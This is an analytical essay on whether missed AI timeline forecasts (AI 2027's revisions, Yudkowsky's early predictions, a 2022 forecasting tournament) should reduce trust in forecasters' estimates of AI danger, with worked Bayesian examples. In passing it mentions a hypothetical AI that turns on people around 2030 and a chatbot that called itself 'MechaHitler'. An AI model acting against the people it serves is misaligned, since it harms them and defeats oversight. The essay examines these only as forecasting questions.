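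A reader in January 2026 had two reasons to be slightly less worried. People would probably have more time to prepare, and the new model projected a smaller speedup of AI research from AI, on which both the forecast date and the danger depend. In the earlier worked example, the danger was 30% if progress accelerates sharply and 5% if it does not. Lowering the probability of sharp acceleration from 50% to 45% would reduce the overall danger from 17.5% to about 16.3%. Even that reduction may be too large, because the team changed its model without having observed that AI helped researchers less than expected.

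### Grading the predictions for 2025

In February 2026, the team compared how fast each measure had moved with the pace predicted in the scenario (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*). They found that overall progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace. In July, with more data, they raised this to about 75%.

The grade implies a later date for superintelligence. The scenario reached it around the end of 2027, 33 months after publication. At 65% of the scenario's pace, the same progress would take about 51 months and end in mid-2029. At 75%, it would take 44 months and end in late 2028. Lifland and Kokotajlo added up to a year to the mid-2029 date because they expected companies' computing power and workforces to grow more slowly.

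Some of the individual results were:

| Measure | Scenario | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| OpenAI's annualized revenue in late 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading AI company worth $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Leading company's advantage over its rivals | 3 to 9 months | 0 to 2 months |

The overall grade depended heavily on how the team averaged such results. Seven of the 15 numerical predictions were about computing power. Counting every prediction equally gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%, while averaging by category gave 58 to 66%. The team preferred the category figures because it considered computing power a less central measure of progress. The grade for METR's time horizon also depended on which version of the forecast it was compared with. The time horizon was growing at 104% of the pace in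 a typical run of the original model in which a superhuman coder arrived in March 2027, but at only 66% of the pace shown in the faulty graph.

The team chose the measures, weights and verdicts used to grade its own scenario, which could have biased the grade in its favor. Its choice of the averaging method that made the scenario look less accurate is evidence against such bias. But the team had recently moved its dates later, so a low grade also agreed with its latest forecast. The verdicts on events described in words left even more room for judgment. For example, AI 2027 predicted that chatbots would no longer misbehave as badly as in 2023 and 2024 unless users prompted them to. In July 2025 Musk's chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler", and the team could not decide how far this counted against the prediction, because users had prompted some of the behavior.

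Outsiders disagreed about the grade. In autumn 2025, *Checking in on AI-2027* had put reality only about a month behind the scenario, while noting that the early predictions were the easiest to verify. The blog Second Thoughts later objected that the 65% mostly reflected things like benchmark scores and data centers. The team itself estimated that AI's boost to AI research was only 17% of what the scenario had predicted. The objection was serious because the rest of the scenario depends on that boost. A team member replied that AI companies' revenue had since exceeded the prediction. That is evidence that customers found AI useful, but weak evidence about whether it was speeding up research.

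None of the grades tested the claim that AI is dangerous. A reader commenting on *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* pointed out that nobody can grade a statement like "the model was aligned" until something goes badly wrong. People could use the grades to estimate when to expect OpenBrain's superintelligence, but not to judge which of the scenario's two endings was more likely.

### Earlier dates in the spring and summer

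In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median forecast for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. The easiest reason to check was that METR's time horizon had been growing faster than expected. Kokotajlo now thought it was doubling every 4 months instead of every 5.5.

He also lowered his estimate of the time horizon an Automated Coder would need from three years to one, because a new model, Claude Opus 4.6, had impressed him. This removes about 1.6 doublings from the forecast, or six months at his new rate. So about a third of his revision could have come from a change of judgment that outsiders cannot check.

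Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, added a method in August that does not use time horizons. It starts from "coding uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers, and assumes that the uplift minus one grows exponentially. Kokotajlo estimated that the uplift was 2, that the uplift minus one was doubling every five months, and that full automation would correspond to an uplift of 20. The wait is then:

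5 × log₂((20 − 1) ÷ (2 − 1)) ≈ 21 months

That gives May 2028, but the starting value is uncertain. A METR study had found an uplift of between 1.04 and 1.2, which METR thought was too low, and Anthropic's employees had reported an average of 4. With the same formula, starting from 1.2 gives spring 2029 and starting from 4 gives September 2027.

After combining three methods, the forecasters still had medians more than two years apart. Kokotajlo's was November 2027, Brendan Halstead's was January 2029 and Lifland's was January 2030. Lifland gave a 10% chance that the Automated Coder would arrive after October 2070.

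These revisions made the warning more urgent but raised the estimated danger only slightly. By McAleese's estimate, each year of preparation lowers the risk by one percentage point, so a date a year and a half earlier raises it by 1.5 points.

### METR's estimate and the return to 2027

The largest revision followed METR's November report on Anthropic. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), METR spent 11 weeks examining the company's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI.

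News outlets such as Scripps News reported the doubling (*Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, 2026), but the figure is uncertain. Lorica notes that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyzes the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence behind METR's conclusions.

If the estimate is right, AI must be speeding up the researchers themselves by much more than a factor of two. Cotra reasons that progress comes from both computing power and better software, so doubling the overall pace through software alone requires software to improve perhaps two to three times as fast. Better software requires both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, researchers must work four to nine times as fast. Faster researchers also use up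 the easy discoveries sooner, so Cotra's rough guess is that AI currently speeds them up tenfold. Anthropic's staff informally reported a speedup of about twelvefold.

Five days after METR's report, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI was now speeding up overall progress by a factor of 1.7. This was five months ahead of the scenario, on the measure that had been furthest behind in February. All the forecasters now expected a "Superhuman AI Researcher" to arrive in 2027, meaning AI so capable that a company would rather dismiss its human researchers than employ the best human team in the world without any AI. In August, Kokotajlo, whose dates were the earliest, had given it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. The team also put the chance of AI that could automate all white-collar work arriving before 2028 at 35 to 65%.

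Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of the team's model had put the chance of a speed-up this large by November 2026 at less than 4%. If METR was right, the team had underestimated the speed-up, and this error was much worse than any it had made by expecting AI too soon.

A probability of 4% means odds of 24 to 1 against. Someone who fully trusted the model should therefore have concluded that the speed-up was probably real only if METR's evidence was more than 24 times as probable with the speed-up as without it. The published figures alone can hardly be that strong, and outsiders cannot weigh the redacted evidence. But the model did not deserve full trust. If a reader gave it a 50% chance of being badly wrong, and thought the speed-up 30% likely in that case, the initial probability would be about 17%, and evidence only five times as probable with the speed-up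 as without it would be enough.

The team also extended trends in Anthropic's automation of research and in employees' reports, which gave dates from late 2027 to mid-2028. But its earliest result, February 2027, came from keeping only the simulated runs that matched METR's estimate. Those runs had a very low probability in the model, and the method treats METR's uncertain estimate as correct.

Other people who took the report seriously were more cautious. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) put the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. Mowshowitz worried that some people were overreacting, and thought many of them should have changed their minds months earlier. METR's own team had not expected a substantial acceleration, according to Mowshowitz, and the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

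Unlike the spring and summer revisions, this one concerned the probability of sharp acceleration, on which both the forecast date and the danger depend. Anyone reassured by the later dates should have been worried by this revision for the same reason. A reader who had lowered the probability to 45% in January now had reason to raise it. At 65%, the danger in the worked example would be about 21%, higher than before the supposed postponement.

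Even so, METR had measured speed, and speed alone does not make AI dangerous. METR considered the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models low. Lifland and colleagues wrote that companies were "not on track to align" a Superhuman AI Researcher. Supporting that claim requires evidence from alignment research, not a measurement of speed.

### How the revisions fare on the five tests

| Published | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
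|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Intelligence explosion (Kokotajlo), superhuman coder (Lifland) | 2028 | 2030 |
| January 2026 | Automated Coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Automated Coder | November 2027 | January 2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | Probably 2027 | Probably 2027 |

The team does well on the tests for honest revision because it published probabilities in advance and has moved its dates in both directions. However, the probabilities were in a technical supplement, while the story and its title, which people still argue about, emphasized 2027. In November 2025, more than seven months after publication, the team added a note to the scenario's page explaining that 2027 was only the most likely year.

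The forecast's record is weaker on milestones, because its headline date has referred to at least three different ones. The team defined each milestone, and in November it gave Kokotajlo's earlier forecast for the new one so readers could compare the two dates. But the dates in the table refer to different milestones, so they don't track changes in a single forecast. The team mostly explained its revisions with evidence that could have supported a change in the opposite direction, such as METR's measurements. The clearest exception is Kokotajlo's lower requirement for the Automated Coder.

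The last test is whether any outcome would have lowered the estimate of the danger. The headline numbers in these updates are all dates, so they do not show this. A team that publishes its median date every few months could also publish its probability of catastrophe, given that the AI arrives.

The forecasts also assume that companies develop AI as fast as is technically possible, while the team itself is calling for a pause. If governments or companies do slow down, a 2027 without the predicted advances will not count against the forecasts. Anyone judging the forecasts should accept this defense only if someone can point to the training runs that companies canceled or delayed.

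The scenario's most important dates have not yet come, so events have neither confirmed nor refuted it. Its superhuman coder is due in March 2027 and its superintelligence around the end of that year. The team has given a 35 to 65% chance that 2028 will begin with no AI able to automate all white-collar work, so that outcome would be a modest miss. The absence of even a Superhuman AI Researcher by then would be a worse one. If both arrive on time, the team will have been right about the timeline, but the danger claim would still be untested, because the AI in the scenario does not turn on people until about 2030.

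## Whether wrong dates make a person's risk judgments less trustworthy

Few readers of a scenario like *AI 2027* can check its frightening parts, so most rely partly on the judgment of the people who wrote it. Critics who make the unreliability argument object to this trust because they think someone who was wrong about when AI would arrive is probably wrong about how dangerous it will be.

### Checking an argument and trusting its author

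In *Experts*, the philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001) imagines that a stranger on the street tells you an advanced mathematical proposition. You have more reason to believe it if the stranger is a mathematics professor than if they are a nine-year-old child. But if the child also gives you a proof and you can check every line, the child's age no longer matters. Similarly, a reader who can check the whole case for AI danger can ignore its author's old forecasts.

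Hardly anyone can check every part of the argument for AI risk. Goldman calls a statement esoteric if it belongs to the expert's field and a layperson cannot tell whether it is true, and exoteric if it lies outside the field and a layperson may be able to check it. "Training will give AI goals that its makers did not intend" is esoteric for most people, but anyone can tell that nanotechnology did not wipe out humanity by 2010. This may be why missed dates get so much attention in public arguments, even though the danger does not depend on them.

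Goldman lists five kinds of evidence that a layperson can use to choose between experts who disagree:

- The experts' arguments. Even a listener who cannot judge the premises may notice that one expert answers every objection and the other answers none. Goldman warns that a polished debater can look better informed than they are.
- Agreement from other experts.
- Appraisals of the experts by people qualified to judge them, including degrees and other credentials.
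- The experts' interests and biases.
- Their track records.

A missed date is one entry in a person's track record and should be weighed against the rest. *Evaluating expertise* notes that track records are sometimes incomplete or do not exist yet, and nobody has a record of correctly judging how dangerous superintelligence is. A missed date is a substitute for that record. The alternative is to look at how an expert reasons, which requires some knowledge of the field.

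### A witness who may be unreliable

Suppose a listener thinks, on all her other evidence, that there is a 10% chance that AI is dangerous. Then a speaker warns her that it is. If the speaker is reliable, he would give this warning 90% of the time if the danger is real and 10% of the time if it is not. If he is unreliable, he would give it 80% of the time either way. She thinks there is a 70% chance that he is reliable, so:

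P(warning | danger) = 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.87

P(warning | no danger) = 0.7 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.31

The likelihood ratio is 0.87/0.31, or about 2.8, which raises her estimate of the danger from 10% to about 24%. If she later learns something that cuts her trust in him to 40%, the ratio falls to about 1.6.

| Trust in the speaker | Estimate of the danger after the warning |
|---|---|
| 100% | 50% |
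| 70% | 24% |
| 40% | 15% |
| 0% | 10% |

Discrediting the speaker moves the listener's estimate back toward the 10% she started with. A warning from someone who would have given it whether or not there was danger is not evidence either way. Her estimate could fall below 10% only if the speaker were more likely to warn when there was no danger, and a few wrong dates would not show that.

But the 10% has to come from somewhere else. A listener who had never heard of the danger might have started with an estimate of 0.1%, and discrediting her only source would bring her estimate back down to nearly that.

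A drop in trust from 70% to 40% is also large. It is justified only if speakers who are unreliable about danger are 3.5 times as likely to miss such a date as reliable ones, for example if 70% of unreliable speakers miss and only 20% of reliable ones do. If the figures were 80% and 60%, because dates are hard for everybody to predict, her trust would fall only to 64% and her estimate of the danger to 21%. Optimists and pessimists about AI have both missed by decades, which makes the smaller drop more plausible for an ordinary miss. The failure of a very confident forecast would justify a larger drop.

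A listener who hears several warnings also has to ask whether they were reached independently. Goldman gives the example of a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes, so their agreement adds no evidence, however many of them there are. If our listener hears the same view from a second speaker who reached it independently, and whom she also trusts at 70%, her estimate rises from 24% to 47%. If the second speaker is only repeating the first, it stays at 24%. Cutting her trust in the first speaker to 40% would then lower her estimate to 33% if the second speaker is independent, but to 15% if the second is repeating the first.

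### Garfinkel's case against deferring to Yudkowsky

The best-known use of the unreliability argument in the AI debate is *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* (2022), by the AI governance researcher Ben Garfinkel. Garfinkel takes the risk seriously, and put the chance of an existential catastrophe from misaligned AI this century in the low to middle single-digit percentages. Yudkowsky had just published an essay suggesting that humanity was almost certain to die and could hope only to "die with dignity". Garfinkel worried that newcomers were adopting this near-certainty out of respect for its author. He argued that they should give Yudkowsky's estimate no more weight than that of any other smart person who had thought about AI risk for a long time.

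Two of Garfinkel's examples are predictions that clearly failed. The first is the nanotechnology forecast, which Yudkowsky last revised in 1999, when he was about 20. In the original passage, he guesses that the technology will arrive "no later than 2010", not that it will kill everyone by then. But he considered its deliberate misuse virtually certain and thought people would survive only if superintelligence came first. According to Garfinkel, this belief was a large part of the reason for founding the institute that became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which at first aimed to build AGI itself.

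The second is a 2001 forecast by Yudkowsky's institute that its AI would "reach transhumanity sometime between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010". The institute also began developing Flare, a programming language for the project, and introduced it with a foreword titled "Earth Needs Flare".

Garfinkel calls his later examples more disputable:

- In a 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson, Yudkowsky imagined a small team in a basement finding a few deep insights and writing an AI that could then reprogram itself. Hanson thought he was underrating computing power and data, and both have since been central to progress in AI.
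- In the early 2010s, Yudkowsky put the chance of catastrophe at around 50%. Garfinkel thinks the arguments of the time had gaps too large to support that figure, partly because they assumed a very sudden take-off.
- In 2016, Yudkowsky gave a prominent place to "coherence arguments", which use a theorem about rational choice to draw conclusions about how advanced AI will behave. Critics have since argued that the theorem implies little or nothing of the kind.

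Garfinkel's last complaint is that Yudkowsky had never publicly taken this record into account.

He admits that the examples are "cherry-picked" and that a full survey would make Yudkowsky look better. This greatly limits what the examples prove. Suppose two people each made 100 bold predictions, and one was right about 90 of them and the other about 50. A critic could easily list five failures by either person, so such a list hardly helps a reader judge which of them is more reliable.

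After a long argument in the comments, Garfinkel published a list of second thoughts. He conceded that he had not really defended his conclusion about how much to defer to Yudkowsky, because he had never weighed the bad predictions against Yudkowsky's reasons for being taken seriously. He also said he should have explained that he chose the examples that first came to mind. He had originally believed these were the predictions that guided Yudkowsky's work at each stage of his career, which would have made them much better evidence, but he realized he could not defend this. In hindsight, he would have claimed only that high confidence in a sudden take-off was unreasonable in the 2000s, and he might have dropped the coherence arguments.

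He still thought the record showed a bias toward dramatic, overconfident predictions. The two clear failures fit that description. They also closely resemble the current warning, since in 1999 Yudkowsky also expected a new technology to kill everyone soon. But both failures come from the same short period of his life.

### Originality, youth and learning from mistakes

Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, agreed that Yudkowsky tends to be overconfident but thought Garfinkel was measuring the wrong thing. Ngo argued that most people with better records have never made a big claim about a new field, and that "a mixed track record is the price of entry" for those who do. Ngo thought deference was mainly useful for deciding which ideas to take seriously, and by 2022 many people had come to share Yudkowsky's concern about AI. Ngo suggested correcting for the overconfidence but still giving Yudkowsky's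 outlook considerable weight.

Garfinkel replied that an original thinker need not be a good judge of probabilities. He wrote that the first person to take the COVID-19 lab-leak theory seriously is not necessarily the best person to ask now whether it is true. Pioneers may be attached to their theories, and some were early only because they were too confident.

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, pointed out to Ngo that the exact probability can matter enormously. Suppose a grant-maker who wants to prevent human extinction is considering work on pandemics. If AI has a 99.99% chance of killing everyone, that work could save humanity only in the one case in 10,000 where AI does not. If AI has a 50% chance, the work could save humanity in half of all cases, so it is 5,000 times as valuable. Other participants guessed that Yudkowsky's real figure was nearer 95%, but the difference would still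 be tenfold.

Ngo answered that a grant-maker should give proponents of each outlook a share of its money and influence, to use on what they consider most important, rather than adopt anyone's probabilities directly. This is a sensible way to fund research when experts disagree, but it does not help a reader who wants to know how worried to be. For that reader, Ngo's defense is a reason to read Yudkowsky closely but does not justify believing the 95% figure.

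Another commenter compared the nanotechnology example to digging up somebody's high-school essays, and admitted to once believing that any given nuclear power plant was quite likely to explode in a given year. Garfinkel answered that twenty is not so young, and that few teenagers devote their careers to such beliefs. An error made at 20 is weaker evidence about a person in his forties than a recent error would be, but it counts for more if he had thought hard about the question and based years of work on his answer.

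Yudkowsky's website tells readers to treat anything he wrote in 2001 or earlier as the work of a different person with the same name. This could show that he has learned from his early predictions, but they remain part of his record. Garfinkel found that when Yudkowsky discussed his early mistakes, he mostly explained why he had taken so long to see that AI might be misaligned, rather than why his forecasts had been wrong. Yudkowsky came closer to addressing the forecasts in his 2021 reply to Cotra's report on biological anchors. He paraphrases a comment on a draft from Muehlhauser, who brought up a "certain teenaged futurist" with AI predictions of his own. Yudkowsky concedes that the point is fair and says that his younger self was at least "plainly and simply wrong in a way that he noticed". He also objects to people who were wrong in their youth and conclude that nobody else can do better.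 He admits his error but does not say how it affects his confidence about AI.

One commenter pointed out that Nate Soares, who came to the field much later, had reached nearly the same estimate as Yudkowsky. Another replied that Soares was then MIRI's executive director and was unlikely to have got the job without agreeing. This is a milder form of Goldman's problem of the guru, since Soares is not a mere follower. But his agreement is still weaker evidence than that of someone who had reached the same view outside Yudkowsky's institute.

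### The bet on mathematical olympiad gold

Garfinkel's examples leave out Yudkowsky's more accurate predictions, including one of the clearest, which came after Garfinkel wrote. Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who expects AI to advance more smoothly, looked for predictions on which they disagreed and managed to agree on one bet, about whether AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Yudkowsky put the probability at 16% and Christiano at 8%, according to a comment on Yudkowsky's *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* (2025). AI reached the gold-medal standard in 2025, so Yudkowsky won.

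Yudkowsky had given the result a 16% chance and Christiano 8%, so a reader who had trusted their judgment on such questions equally should have moved to about 67% for Yudkowsky. If AI had failed, trust in Yudkowsky would have slipped only to about 48%, because the two had given failure similar chances, 84% and 92%. Yudkowsky therefore stood to gain more trust from the bet than he could lose. Still, it was a modest success, because he had also considered the outcome unlikely. Someone who had given it a 50% chance would deserve about three times as much credit.

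The bet tested a disagreement about whether AI progress comes in sudden jumps, so it is better evidence about the danger than a correct prediction on an unrelated question would be. If progress does come in jumps, developers may get little warning before AI becomes too strong to control. But one jump in mathematics is weak evidence about how an AI would behave afterward.

### Dates implied by a bet and a tweet

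Yudkowsky now thinks naming particular years harms clear thinking, and he mostly avoids it. Some critics think he suggests dates anyway. They raised this complaint in December 2025, when he asked readers to test his belief that Open Philanthropy and researchers in Oxford had funded AI work based on dates that were too late and danger estimates that were too low.

A commenter on *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* argued that Yudkowsky had implied his own dates for AI able to destroy humanity. In 2017 he made an even-odds bet with the economist Bryan Caplan that AI would kill everyone by January 1, 2030. Just after ChatGPT launched, he tweeted that parents conceiving a child that day "may have a fair chance" of seeing the child reach kindergarten, which the commenter calculated as September 2028. From these statements, the commenter inferred a median between 2028 and 2030. If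 such AI came after 2037, the commenter thought, Yudkowsky's implied dates would look worse than the explicit median of 2050 in Cotra's report, which he had attacked.

Yudkowsky replied that it is better to say "I don't know" than to say "a bunch of wrong stuff". He had told Cotra only that her premises were false and, because people insisted that he say which way her dates were wrong, that they were too late.

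Neither of the commenter's two examples gives a clear median. Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* describes the odds in Yudkowsky's bet with Caplan as "not totally" serious, and Yudkowsky warned that the bet did not necessarily express a strong view. The other example is a tweet he wrote to dampen excitement about ChatGPT, and its phrase "a fair chance" could mean 30% or 70%. But in his 2021 reply to Cotra, he admitted that his behavior seemed to reveal "a distribution whose median seems to fall well before 2050". That is a forecast, though a vague one, and rapid progress since then has made it look better than Cotra's.

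The charge is therefore mostly fair, but it concerns how easily people can hold Yudkowsky to account. It doesn't show that he was wrong, because the kindergarten date and the end of the Caplan bet are both still in the future. If 2030 begins with everyone alive, he will be able to say that he never made a serious prediction, and his critics will say that he frightened people with one. A published probability would have settled that dispute, and it would also have earned him more credit if AI does arrive early.

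### Which errors carry over to judgments of danger

A wrong date should reduce trust in a danger estimate only if whatever caused the first error is also likely to affect the second.

| Why the date was wrong | Likely effect on the same person's danger estimate |
|---|---|
| Habitual overconfidence | Too close to 0% or 100% |
| A taste for dramatic conclusions | Too high |
| Ignorance of hardware trends | None, unless the case for danger also relies on them |
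| A commercial reason to promise fast progress | Unclear, since a company may also want to play down the danger |
| Bad luck with a well-judged forecast | None |

Overconfidence is the most serious of these because it is a habit that can affect any judgment. Suppose that only 70% of the events a forecaster calls 95% likely happen. She is wrong six times as often as she expects, and a reader should treat her 95% for catastrophe as a much lower probability. Garfinkel's examples suggest that Yudkowsky has this habit, and even some of his defenders agree. But examples chosen because they failed can't show how often he is wrong, or how far to lower his estimate. One commenter's rough suggestion was to keep his "we're probably doomed" and drop the 99%.

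Not knowing hardware trends usually doesn't make a person's risk judgments less trustworthy. Cotra's date was too late largely because she underestimated how fast algorithms would improve, and that mistake is also no evidence of how well she can judge whether an AI will obey its makers.

Yudkowsky's underestimate of the computing power AI would need is a harder case. He believed that a few insights and an ordinary computer would be enough, which made an early date seem more likely. It also made the danger seem greater, because a team in a basement could produce superintelligence before anyone else noticed. The data centers that companies now need are much easier to see and regulate. His error therefore weakens one of his old reasons for alarm, both for readers who checked the argument and for those who trusted him. But it does not refute his broader expectation of a sudden take-off. METR's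 finding that AI is already speeding up research at Anthropic makes that expectation more plausible than it was when Garfinkel wrote.

People with similar dates can also disagree widely about the danger. Replying to Yudkowsky's complaint about Oxford, a commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* listed the median AGI dates that eight people gave in a 2017 exercise at the university's Future of Humanity Institute. The dates ranged from 2024 to 2079, and the middle one was 2034. If Yudkowsky is right that the Oxford researchers saw little danger, most of them did so while expecting AGI within about 20 years. Even if their dates prove right, that would not make them right about the danger. Data on forecasters would be needed to show how often people who are right about dates are also right about risks.

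### Confident sceptics with failed forecasts

Many people who doubt the danger have also made bad predictions about AI. Garfinkel notes that Hanson, in the same 2008 debate, praised Cyc, a project to give computers common sense by writing down millions of facts and rules by hand. Cyc now looks like a dead end. Marcus called it "pure fantasy" to expect the kind of mathematical advance that AI made about a year later. A group of superforecasters thought an AI catastrophe much less likely than Open Philanthropy's staff did. In 2022 they predicted that the most expensive AI training run of 2024 would cost $35 million and that the figure would reach only $300 million by 2050. In her report, Cotra had expected a $1 billion run by 2025.

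A wrong forecast counts more against a person's risk judgment when both rest on the same assumption. The superforecasters misjudged how much companies would spend, which may have little to do with how they judge catastrophe. Marcus's mistake matters more if he doubts that AI could kill everyone because he thinks today's methods are too weak, and less if he doubts it because he thinks people would notice the threat and stop it.

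The witness calculation also applies to sceptics. Suppose a reliable sceptic reassures people 90% of the time if there is no danger and 10% of the time if there is, while an unreliable one reassures them 80% of the time either way. If a listener is 70% confident that the sceptic is reliable, the reassurance lowers her estimate of the probability of danger from 10% to about 4%. If a failed forecast then cuts her confidence in the sceptic to 40%, her estimate rises to about 6%. Losing all confidence in the sceptic would return her estimate to 10%, but no higher.

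Now suppose that she hears both the warning and the reassurance, and trusts both speakers at 70%. The two cancel out, and she stays at 10%. If she learns that both have made bad forecasts and cuts her trust in each to 40%, she is still at 10%. But if she cuts her trust only in the speaker who warned her, her estimate falls to 6%, even though she has learned nothing about AI.

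## Whether accurate short-term forecasters see less risk

The unreliability argument depends on the assumption that people who judge near events well also judge distant dangers well. If that is true, and most people misjudge the danger from AI in the same direction, the best short-term forecasters should give noticeably lower or higher estimates than most people do, which researchers can check.

Participants in a 2022 forecasting tournament gave both short-term forecasts and long-term risk estimates. Enough of the short-term questions have now resolved to compare the participants' accuracy with their risk estimates.

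### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The tournament ran from June to October 2022 with 169 participants, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*. Eighty were superforecasters, whose good records came from forecasting things such as foreign elections and the price of gold. The other 89 were experts in fields including AI, nuclear weapons and biological threats.

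Ezra Karger, an economist who helped run the tournament, described its four stages in an interview by Rodriguez and Harris (2024), *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. Participants first made forecasts alone. They then joined teams made up only of superforecasters or only of experts, and could revise their answers. In the third stage, the organizers mixed the two kinds of team, and in the fourth, each team looked at the other teams' forecasts.

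The organizers rewarded accuracy and paid cash prizes to people whose teammates found their explanations most useful. They could not wait until 2100 to check forecasts about that year, so for questions about years after 2030, they instead rewarded people for predicting what other participants would say.

At the start, AI experts put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 6%, and superforecasters put it at 0.5%. By the end, the experts' figure had fallen to 3% and the superforecasters' to 0.38%. The gap had halved in percentage points, but the experts' figure was still about eight times as high. Karger was unsure whether the experts had lowered their estimate because of argument or because of the news during those months.

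The two groups differed in more than forecasting skill. Commenters on the institute's announcement pointed out that 42% of the experts, but only 9% of the superforecasters, had attended a meetup of effective altruists, a movement that has long worked on AI risk. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. But the superforecasters who took part may have been more worried than superforecasters in general, since three others told Karger they would not take part because they thought the experts were wrong about the risks.

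### How the short-term forecasts turned out

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports differences in accuracy in standard deviations, a measure of how widely scores spread. The most accurate group of participants beat the least accurate by only 0.18 standard deviations, roughly the distance between the 50th and 57th percentiles. Chance could easily explain that gap. Superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own fields did almost equally well. Educated members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, at about the 3rd percentile.

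Both groups badly underestimated AI, the superforecasters more so. The table shows how much probability each group had given to what happened.

| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
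| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Superforecasters were more accurate than experts about green technology, however. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Both groups also greatly overestimated carbon capture, the experts by more. The experts had expected faster change than the superforecasters in both AI and green technology, which made them more accurate only about AI.

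Neither group did well by a tougher standard, since individual forecasters failed to beat a rule that assumed nothing would change or another that extended the current trend. These rules did well partly because many questions concerned rare events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. Nearly everyone gets such questions right, so they also do little to separate good forecasters from mediocre ones.

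### What a correlation near zero can show

The Forecasting Research Institute compared participants' short-term accuracy with their estimates of long-term risks. The correlation coefficients, which can range from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no linear relationship, were close to zero, and none was statistically significant. Accurate forecasters were not consistently more or less worried than the others.

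This is evidence against a strong link, but a moderate one could have escaped notice. A person's score over a few dozen questions reflects luck as well as skill, and luck weakens any correlation:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(share of the variation in scores that comes from lasting skill)

If that share is a quarter, its square root is one half, so a true correlation of 0.3 would appear as 0.15. With 169 participants, chance alone often produces coefficients of up to about 0.15 in either direction, so an observed correlation of zero would be compatible with any true correlation between roughly −0.3 and 0.3. Even at 0.3, differences in skill would account for only 9% of the variation in risk estimates. But if the share were as low as 4%, an observed zero would be compatible with a true correlation as high as 0.75.

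The 38 questions also provide fewer than 38 separate tests. All four AI results had the same cause, unexpectedly fast improvement in language models. The experts gave each result two to four times the probability that the superforecasters did. If the four results amount to a single test, a listener who had trusted the two groups equally about AI progress should now be between 68% and 79% confident in the experts. If the results were independent, the combined likelihood ratio would be about 65, and the listener's confidence should be 98%.

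The participants were also all fairly skilled, which makes a link harder to see. Height matters in basketball, for example, but it is a poor guide to who is best among professionals, because nearly all of them are tall. Adding less skilled people would help only if their risk estimates were reasonably stable. Several hundred members of the public told the organizers that AI had a 2% chance of causing extinction by 2100, a figure between those of the two main groups. After the same people saw a list of rare events with known probabilities, such as death by lightning, their median answer was one in 30 million. Estimates that can fall 600,000-fold after such a prompt are too unstable to show a link with skill.

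The very best forecasters may differ. One commenter on the institute's announcement noted that three strong performers in the blogger Scott Alexander's forecasting contests, including the Metaculus community, put AI risk higher than the average superforecaster does. The commenter conceded that three cases are very few and that people in the same circles influence one another.

A zero correlation could also occur even if skill did carry over to distant risks. Suppose the true risk is 2%, good forecasters all say about 2%, and poor forecasters are as likely to say 0.2% as 20%. The poor forecasters' estimates would be less accurate, but their average on a logarithmic scale would still be about 2%. To detect this, researchers would have to check whether the spread of estimates changes with accuracy, as well as whether the estimates rise or fall. Knowing which forecasters are more accurate would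 still not help a reader much, since the median estimate would be the same in both groups.

The greatest limitation is that the short-term forecasts cover three years, while the risk forecasts cover a century. In September 2024, before the results were in, Karger predicted "a muddy picture" for this reason. He had compared the third of participants most worried about AI with the third least worried and found that their short-term forecasts hardly differed, so the results could do little to show which group was right about the risk.

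The Forecasting Research Institute then brought together 22 people, some of whom put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20% while the others put it at 0.12%. They searched for questions with answers by 2030 that would change their minds. According to Karger, even the best question would narrow the gap by only about one percentage point on average.

The sceptics and the worried group largely agreed about when powerful AI would arrive. The sceptics gave a 90% chance, and the worried group 88%, that by 2100 AI would surpass people at thinking in at least 95% of economically relevant fields. The sceptics put the chance of an AI disaster in the next 1,000 years at 30%, and the worried group put it at 40%, counting some outcomes less extreme than extinction. Much of their disagreement was about how soon harm would follow the arrival of such AI. A missed arrival date or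 a benchmark score from 2024 has little bearing on that question.

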